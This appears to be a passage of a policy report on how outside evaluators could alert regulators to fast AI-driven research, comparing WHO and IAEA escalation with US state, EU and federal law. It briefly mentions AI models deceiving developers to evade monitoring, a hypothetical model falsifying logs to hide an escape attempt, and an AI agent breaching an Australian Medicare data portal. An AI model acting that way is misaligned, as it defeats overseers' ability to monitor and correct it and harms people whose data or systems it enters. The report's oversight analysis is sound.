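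The evaluator has also seen an internal forecast that the company's next model, due in three weeks, will raise the figure to 2.2. The contract counts only finished models, so the regulator would normally have to wait for the next quarterly reading, on about day 90, and then another ten days for confirmation and a reply. By then the company, working at 1.9 times its old pace, would have made progress that used to take more than six months.

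The panel can force an earlier briefing. One member objects that forecasts are often wrong, and that the company may stop sharing them if the evaluator reports one to a regulator. The other two think a confidential briefing does little harm if it is mistaken, so under the cost-loss rule they don't need to be very sure. They vote to tell the regulator that the company may be close to doubling its pace, that this depends on an unfinished model, and that the company disputes the current figure.

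The objecting member may still turn out to be right about the forecasts. If the company stops sharing them, the next contract could make them part of the required data. It could also change the trigger if 2 times proves too high or too low. But neither side should be able to change the trigger after a reading has come in and before the process has finished.

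## How the WHO and the IAEA escalate over a member state's objection

A contract with a developer can let an evaluator go to a regulator even when the developer disputes the evidence. Two international bodies have long had similar powers over governments. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, may have to announce a dangerous outbreak that a government would rather keep secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, may have to report that a government can't account for its uranium. Neither can enter a country without its consent, so both get most of their information from the governments they may have to expose.

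### What governments must tell the WHO

In 2003 the disease SARS spread to more than two dozen countries after China had concealed the early cases. Countries responded in 2005 by rewriting the International Health Regulations, which had covered only a short list of named diseases. Under the new rules, a government that detects a worrying outbreak has to answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
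2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human flu, one case is enough. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), gives it another 24 hours to notify, so the WHO should hear within about three days.

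The test is deliberately easy to meet. If several nurses at one hospital died of an unexplained fever, the event would be both serious and unusual. The government would have to report it without waiting to identify the disease or prove that it could spread abroad.

The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has.

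The rules on confidentiality favour governments that report promptly. If a government notifies the WHO of an outbreak, the WHO generally can't share the details with other governments until at least one of these conditions holds:

- the WHO has declared an international emergency;
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries;
- there is evidence that control measures will probably fail, or that the country can't carry them out;
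- the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international controls.

The WHO then sends other governments, in confidence, what they need to protect themselves. These limits don't cover reports from journalists or doctors, so a government that waits for someone else to reveal an outbreak has less protection. A contract with an AI developer could include a similar incentive, for example by giving the company more time to respond if it discloses a speed-up before the evaluator finds it.

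The WHO has less freedom to tell the public. Once it has shared a government's information with other governments, it may publish that information only if other facts about the outbreak are already public and people need an authoritative account. This lets it correct a rumour, but it can't be the first to tell the public about an outbreak unless it declares an emergency.

### Who declares an emergency

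A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether one exists, but must first consult the government of the affected country. If they agree, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts what the WHO should recommend. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The government can then put its case to the committee before the Director-General decides.

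An objecting government can therefore delay a declaration, but neither it nor the committee can veto one. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members had advised against it.

The recommendations that follow a declaration aren't binding, and they lapse after three months unless the WHO extends them. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that declarations still influence decisions within countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments cited them to justify restrictions, and courts considered them when deciding whether those restrictions were lawful.

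### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola to the WHO in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control. That month, WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies, according to internal emails that became public the next year. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

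An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response called the delay unjustifiable. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, since governments could have ignored it, but most of the foreign money and staff arrived after August. WHO officials held back partly because they expected the affected governments to object, even though those governments had no power to block a declaration. An evaluator might similarly soften a report to keep a company's goodwill.

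The WHO was much faster with COVID-19, but still hesitated. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and got it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. While the WHO publicly praised China's openness, its officials complained in internal meetings that China was sharing too little data, as recordings later showed.

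The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because they had no intermediate level of alert to recommend. Tedros waited until the committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, which he made that day. In the week between the meetings, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, though some of this increase came from more testing.

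Tedros could have declared the emergency on 23 January, but overruling half of his own experts would have been hard to defend. Another independent panel concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it at the first meeting, and criticised governments that waited through February before taking serious action. The lost week may therefore have mattered less than the weeks that followed, when many countries did little even though the WHO had given its highest level of warning.

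### A penalty for reporting

On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the WHO named Omicron two days later. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on 25 November, and the United States and the European Union followed with their own restrictions. The WHO had advised against such bans. South Africa's government said the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its skill at detecting new variants.

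The bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch scientists found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. South Africa had identified and announced Omicron quickly, and other countries treated South Africa as if it were the only source.

The first AI developer to let evaluators measure its acceleration could have the same experience. METR's November finding concerns Anthropic because Anthropic gave METR access. Another company could be accelerating just as fast without outsiders knowing. If a government responded by restricting only Anthropic, other companies would learn that opening their records is dangerous. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking every large developer for the same measurements as soon as one of them reports a speed-up.

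### New rules and a new Ebola emergency

Countries amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that the United States and a few other governments formally rejected the amendments, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health policy. It considers the rejections misguided.

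One amendment created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the WHO must find that a communicable disease meets all four of these conditions:

- it is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
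- it needs rapid and fair international action involving whole governments and societies.

This doesn't solve the problem of January 2020, when the committee needed a level *below* an emergency. Negotiators considered adding an "early action alert" but dropped it.

Another amendment applies when a government rejects the WHO's offer to help assess a serious outbreak. The WHO could already tell other governments what it knew, but under the amendment it "should" do so when the danger is great enough. This is still weaker than a duty, but an official who shares the information can now cite a rule that favours sharing.

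On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this was the first declaration under the amended rules and the first any Director-General had made before the expert committee met. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the recommendations that followed, dated 22 May.

According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two more people, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Uganda's capital on 15 and 16 May. Eight of the first 13 samples from the Congo had been positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than the official count. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this type of Ebola. Tedros treated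 the uncertainty about the outbreak's size as one of the reasons to declare an emergency, whereas in 2020 several committee members had wanted to wait for more information.

He thanked both governments for their frankness and urged other countries not to close their borders. Völkerrechtsblog reports that within days the United States banned many travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan by nationality, although the WHO's statement had listed no cases in South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of all three countries for 90 days. Völkerrechtsblog warns that such bans may discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks.

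Under the regulations, a country that goes further than the WHO recommends must justify its measures on public health grounds, notify the WHO within 48 hours, and reconsider the measures if the WHO finds them unjustified. But the WHO can't penalize a country that keeps them.

The outbreak also showed that warnings depend on people who watch for threats. The US government had cancelled about 80 per cent of its foreign aid agency's global health awards, and thousands of health workers who used to spot outbreaks had lost their jobs. American officials learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed a border.

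### From an inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA deals with governments that may be hiding something deliberately. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them, and agree to let the agency check that they use all their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lays down what happens if a country breaks its inspection agreement:

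1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
3. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the country to put it right at once.
4. The Board reports the finding to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the country doesn't fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment and materials back. The agency can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

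The IAEA's own penalties are mild, so the serious step is reporting a country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six countries that the agency had reported by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

Carlson points out that inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. The standard inspection agreement therefore lets the Board report a country if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone into weapons. Carlson argues that the Board still needs enough evidence to show that diversion is more likely than not, and must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the country offers. Refusing to cooperate with inspectors can itself count as non-compliance.

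The Board also has a lot of discretion. Carlson notes that countries have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The Statute requires the Board to report a finding of non-compliance but sets no deadline, and the Board has twice delayed reporting a finding on Iran.

### North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006

IAEA inspectors first visited North Korea's nuclear sites in 1992. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that the country had done so several times and might be hiding plutonium. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from this work. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and voted to report it to the Security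 Council.

The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. American and North Korean officials used the time to talk, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect. After another crisis in 1994, the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under the agency's supervision. The freeze lasted until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

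The IAEA was probably right about North Korea's plutonium, and its report did not immediately end inspectors' access. They monitored the frozen sites for eight years but never got a full history of the plutonium.

With Iran, the Board moved more slowly. By November 2003 the agency had established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, but the Board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had resumed some of the work it had suspended for the talks, but didn't report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. Iran responded by ending the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily, and it resumed uranium enrichment, which produces fuel for reactors or, at higher levels, material for bombs.

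Inspectors could still visit the sites that Iran had declared. Iran restored much of the wider access they had lost when a deal agreed the year before took effect in January 2016 and lifted sanctions. By then, nearly ten years had passed and Iran had built up a far larger enrichment programme.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, with 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and does not accuse Iran of building a bomb. The Board added that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. It put off deciding when to report to the Security Council.

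Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The table shows how long the Board then waited. Most of the dates come from the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments.

| Board meeting | What the Board did | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found non-compliance but put off the report | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |
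| September 2025 | Put off the report | Iran and the agency agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites |
| November 2025 | Demanded full compliance and information about the enriched uranium, but did not report Iran | Iran cancelled the agreement on inspections |
| March 2026 | Put off the report | Israel and the United States had attacked Iran again on 28 February |
| June 2026 | Restated the finding and warned of further action | Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear site during the next reporting period |
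| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | The United States and Iran were still at war |

In the final vote, on 9 September 2026, the Board decided by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The four governments argued that more time had not improved Iran's cooperation and that the agency's staff had done their job, so "it's time that the Board do the same". The case for waiting was that each delay gave diplomacy another chance, and in September 2025 diplomacy briefly seemed to work.

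In bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), an Iranian spokesman called the decision unlawful and political, and blamed the attacks for the lack of inspections. According to the article, the referral does not itself impose sanctions, and Russia and China, which both voted against it, could veto new ones. The case reached the Security Council, the highest authority available to the agency, fifteen months after the finding, and the Council may not act on it.

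The referral has not brought the inspectors back either. At a Security Council meeting in October, their chief, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026). *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran replied in November that it would not discuss the matter while the US president was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The four Western governments told the Board that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevented access to the bombed sites.

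The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, so by November they had missed about 17 checks in a row. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about in June 2025. They had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started.

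It is hard to say how much of this access the agency lost because of its own finding. Iran has retaliated against milder criticism. It removed 27 of the agency's cameras when the Board censured it in June 2022, and it cancelled the agreement on inspections after the resolution of November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* attributes the cancellation to that resolution. But Iran let inspectors stay in the country through years of such resolutions and closed the most important sites only after two countries had bombed them, so the bombing is a more likely cause of the closures than the Board's vote. Israel had also prepared its attack well before the vote, so the finding probably didn't cause the war, although Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext.

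The agency also has trouble keeping information confidential. In November, Iran complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential. The Associated Press reported this from a confidential agency report on the day the agency sent it to member states. An evaluator that briefs dozens of governments at once should expect what it tells them to reach the press just as quickly.

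### Where a private evaluator stands

| | WHO | IAEA | Evaluator such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Regulations that require governments to report outbreaks | A treaty and an inspection agreement with each country | A contract with the developer |
| Who decides | One official, after consulting the government and experts | A board of 35 governments, by vote | The evaluator decides on its conclusions; the developer can remove evidence |
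| Access afterwards | Usually continues, because the country needs help | Often shrinks, and can take years to recover | Nobody has tested it with a deliberate breach |

Governments agreed in advance to the rules that the WHO and the IAEA enforce, so a warning from either body does not breach confidence, even if the government objects. METR had such an agreement only for its conclusions. But the mandates of the WHO and the IAEA still depend on consent, since the United States could reject the new health rules and North Korea could announce that it was leaving the treaty.

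Notice periods make it harder to leave suddenly. North Korea's three months of notice gave negotiators time to change its mind. A contract could require an AI developer to give 90 days' notice before ending an evaluator's access, and let the evaluator keep working during that time and then brief a regulator. Ninety days would be longer than METR's whole stay at Anthropic in 2026. The developer might still stop answering questions, but the regulator would know that something had changed.

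How each body makes decisions also affects how fast it can warn. In May 2026, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency the day after the second case in Uganda's capital. The IAEA's Board took 15 months to report a finding it had already made, because its members had interests in the dispute and in the talks with Iran. If AI companies set up a joint board to decide when to report one of the companies, it would probably be slower still, since each company would know that it might be reported next. A small independent panel would avoid that problem.

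Independent decision-makers can also be too cautious, as the WHO's leaders were in 2014. The WHO's rules limit how long the affected government can delay a declaration, but they set no deadline for the Director-General. That gap is a good reason to limit how long a panel can pause a warning.

Whether an outside body keeps its access probably depends on what the other side gains from cooperating. A country with an Ebola outbreak needs vaccines, money and doctors, so it has good reasons to keep talking to the WHO. A government that may be hiding uranium gains little from letting inspectors in. An AI developer falls somewhere between them. It isn't breaking a law by moving fast and doesn't need emergency help, but it benefits when a credible outsider confirms its safety claims. Anthropic publicly accepted most of METR's November conclusions, which is closer to how the Congo and Uganda behaved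 than to how Iran did. However, METR had stayed within its contract, so Anthropic had no breach to punish.

A regulator could make cooperation more attractive by, for example, letting developers that host an evaluator release new models sooner than those that don't. It would have to keep that benefit in place after bad news, or developers would be penalized for openness, as South Africa was.

An evaluator could also be given a power like the IAEA's to report that it can't verify something. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divided its compute, METR could only disclose that the check had been dropped. Under a clause modelled on the IAEA's rules, METR could have asked Anthropic for an explanation and, if the answer was poor, told a regulator that it couldn't confirm how the company was using its chips. The regulator could then have asked for the records. The clause wouldn't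 need to treat a dropped check as proof of wrongdoing, since a company may have an innocent reason, such as too few staff to prepare the data.

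## Which warnings the law already requires or protects

No law yet lets an AI evaluator report to a regulator that it can't verify what a developer is doing. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but these laws require developers to report, mostly on events that have already caused harm, and they mainly protect employees who speak up. They offer little help to an evaluator like METR that has evidence that research has sped up but has not yet hurt anyone.

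### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law's text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

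1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

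Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without causing harm. If a model falsified its activity logs to hide an attempted escape, the developer might have to report it even if staff caught the model within an hour. The developer would not have to report that its pace of research had tripled.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The developer's work must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must evade control, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction. The definition doesn't include faster research, though it could bring any of these closer.

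Legislators chose this narrow scope. Amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York's legislature first passed a broader version of its RAISE Act, which would have required reports of some events that merely showed an increased risk, such as a critical failure of a developer's controls. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Acceleration is a trend, and even the broader version required reports only of events.

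The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow definitions. It argues that near misses and early warning signs are better shared voluntarily, because broad mandatory rules could overwhelm officials with reports and make companies less willing to share anything else. The argument is good when applied to anomalies in model behaviour, which may be very common, but weak when applied to acceleration, because six companies each reporting one growth estimate a quarter would produce only 24 reports a year.

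### What California hears about work inside a company

SB 53 offers a more promising route for evidence of acceleration. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The summary doesn't have to cover how fast research is going. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might have crossed the company's acceleration threshold. A summary could honestly report only the first conclusion and leave California unaware of the second. A developer could prevent this by putting an acceleration threshold in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for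 each violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework.

Only officials who need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't expressly let them share the summaries. California officials who learned about acceleration from a summary might therefore hesitate to tell the federal government.

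The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban would probably not have applied when Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled its pace. That was the company's best guess, and a court might not treat a statement about pace as one about catastrophic risk.

Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish under California's SB 53, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Liam Byrne's committee in the UK made much the same request when it asked Anthropic to justify each redaction in METR's report. California's rule doesn't apply to that report, because METR published it and no law required it.

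### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California and New York have no such requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as covering models' risks and what the developer does about them.

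An auditor with that job could come across evidence of acceleration, and would have a clear reason to examine it if the developer's framework treated acceleration as a risk. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. It has to give the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general only if they ask, though they can learn from the summary that the report exists.

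An annual audit is also slow. If a company doubled its pace in January, the state might not learn of it until the following January. According to Crowell & Moring, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, so METR might have to show that its free tokens don't count as a financial interest.

The Illinois Senate Democrats say developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois's definition of an incident resembles California's. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, large developers must also send the emergency agency periodic summaries of risks from internal use, so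 Illinois may receive the same kind of document as California.

### Forecasts in the European Union

The European Union's rules come closest to covering acceleration before it causes harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

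The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It also lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that companies should consider when identifying systemic risks.

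Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must also estimate when they will next have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties, in a safety framework that they give to the AI Office. If a company's research doubled in speed, a model it had expected in twelve months might arrive in six. An honest company would then change its estimate, and the AI Office could ask why. No American state requires such an estimate.

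But the forecast is about when the company will reach a risk tier, so the AI Office would have to infer the speed-up from it. The company also chooses its own tiers, and might not revise the estimate until it next updates the framework. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only to speed up its own research. That argument weakens if the developer later sells the model or builds a product on it, but by then the model may have done months of research.

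### The Medicare portal

A government may not learn of an AI incident until months after it happens. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

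The American state laws might not have made the warning any faster. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage near $1 billion from the breach, so under SB 53 OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company. The report would have gone to California, which has no duty to tell Australia. The 15 days to report would have started only when OpenAI discovered the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time.

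A government could learn of acceleration just as late, and would be less likely to discover it unaided, because its own records don't show how fast a company's research is moving. Australian officials, by contrast, might have found the breach in their own computer logs.

### Who can speak without being punished

Suppose an employee who assesses catastrophic risks, an engineer who trains models, and an outside evaluator all learn that a developer in California has doubled its pace. Their legal positions are very different.

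SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess risk. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable grounds for believing that the danger exists, and so would have to connect AI acceleration to something like a cyberattack or a loss of control.

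The engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking and so does not cover a warning about fast research if that research is legal.

The evaluator works for someone else, so neither protection applies. As a member of the public, the evaluator can use California's channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but a speed-up doesn't count as one. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from suing the evaluator for breach of contract.

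Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's whistleblower protections as stronger, but the Illinois Senate Democrats' summary also refers to employees. An older New York labour law covers individual contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. METR's researchers would still struggle to use it at Anthropic, since they work for METR and Anthropic doesn't pay them.

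Congress has considered something similar for the whole country. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe three proposals, none of which had become law when they wrote in August:

- Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.
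- An amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced in June 2026, has nearly identical protections and extends them to contractors.
- A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has whistleblower protections of its own.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the defence bill the best chance of a vote. They prefer its standard to California's because it doesn't require a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

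Evidence of acceleration might still fail that standard. Federal courts have applied the same wording to government employees for years, and they consider how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. An intelligence explosion would rate high on severity, but METR's published findings give no probability or date for a catastrophe, so a judge could find the danger too speculative. Someone who had seen the redacted analysis of bottlenecks might have a stronger or weaker case.

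The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, covering those who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and suppliers' staff. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Whistleblowers aren't liable for breaking a promise of secrecy if they reasonably believe they have to disclose confidential information to reveal a breach. They may go public if officials don't act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches in November 2025.

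An outside evaluator could well qualify for European whistleblower protection, but only if the developer may have broken EU law. Giving the AI Office a false forecast might count as a breach, but fast research alone would not. The protection might also be of little help if a Californian company sued a METR researcher in California.

### Taking trade secrets to an official

A federal law gives outsiders some protection in the United States. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people aren't liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret if they meet both of these conditions:

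1. They tell a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence.
2. They do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Any individual can qualify for the immunity, including a member of an evaluator's staff. But a METR researcher who told the Commerce Department that Anthropic had doubled its pace would meet only the first condition, because doubling it isn't illegal. The Act doesn't cover disclosures to the press or to foreign officials, so a researcher couldn't have relied on it to give the redacted evidence to Byrne's committee. It also gives immunity only from trade-secret claims. A developer could still sue for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce the contract against someone for reporting a crime.

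Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules forbid anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. If an evaluator's employee believed that a company had misled investors about how fast AI was improving its models, the company could not lawfully enforce a non-disclosure agreement to keep that employee from telling the SEC. This may be the strongest protection in American law for an outsider with evidence of acceleration. But it depends on a false or misleading statement to investors, and it would not prevent the company from ending the evaluator's access.

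An evaluator can also speak if a legislature compels it to, since a private contract is generally no defence against a congressional subpoena, but an invitation to testify doesn't have that force. On 30 September 2026, while METR's team was still working at Anthropic, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing was about rogue agents, not acceleration. If a senator had asked him how fast Anthropic was progressing, Anthropic's right to redact non-public information would have been a reason not to answer, and a subpoena could have removed that reason.

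### Telling investors

Securities law can also make a company warn the public itself. A company that sells shares must describe the main risks to investors and is liable for misleading them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. On 10 November, the company amended the public version to state that it had met its acceleration threshold.

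A general warning of this kind protects a company from lawsuits but tells readers little about the size or timing of the danger. Once its shares are trading, a company must report certain events within four business days, but faster research is not one of them. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. A company that never mentions its pace of research may therefore face less legal risk than one that describes it imprecisely, which discourages candour about acceleration.

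This route covers only some developers. Shares in Google's parent company and Meta have been publicly traded for years, and Anthropic's have been since November, but Basu reports that OpenAI has delayed its share sale. Even for listed companies, the test is whether information would matter to a reasonable investor, who might welcome a doubling in the pace of AI progress that would alarm a safety official.

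### Auditors under the White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied mainly on promises. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, calls for four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should also stop models from getting into other people's systems, a problem that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported by then.

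An external auditor could find evidence of acceleration while checking how a company monitors its models' capabilities. But in Mascellino's account, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Unlike a financial auditor under section 10A, the AI auditor has no duty to tell a regulator if the board does nothing. The Accord also does not override a contract that forbids the auditor to tell anyone else.

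The Accord also doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap is real, and a company could choose an auditor whose remit doesn't cover the speed of research.

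On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to the same report.

The White House also used the occasion to reassure people about encryption, after rumours in November that AI could break it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials gave the public this conclusion without the evidence, but they had evidently assessed a new capability that was not a reported accident. They can therefore sometimes learn about such capabilities without a law that requires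 disclosure.

If Congress turned the Accord into law, the new law could also change how developers comply with state law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must designate federal requirements that are at least equivalent to its own on incident reports, audits and reducing catastrophic risk, and developers could then comply with the federal requirements instead. California has a similar provision for incident reports. A federal duty to report acceleration could fill most of the gaps in this table, but a federal law that copied the states' definition of an incident would leave them open.

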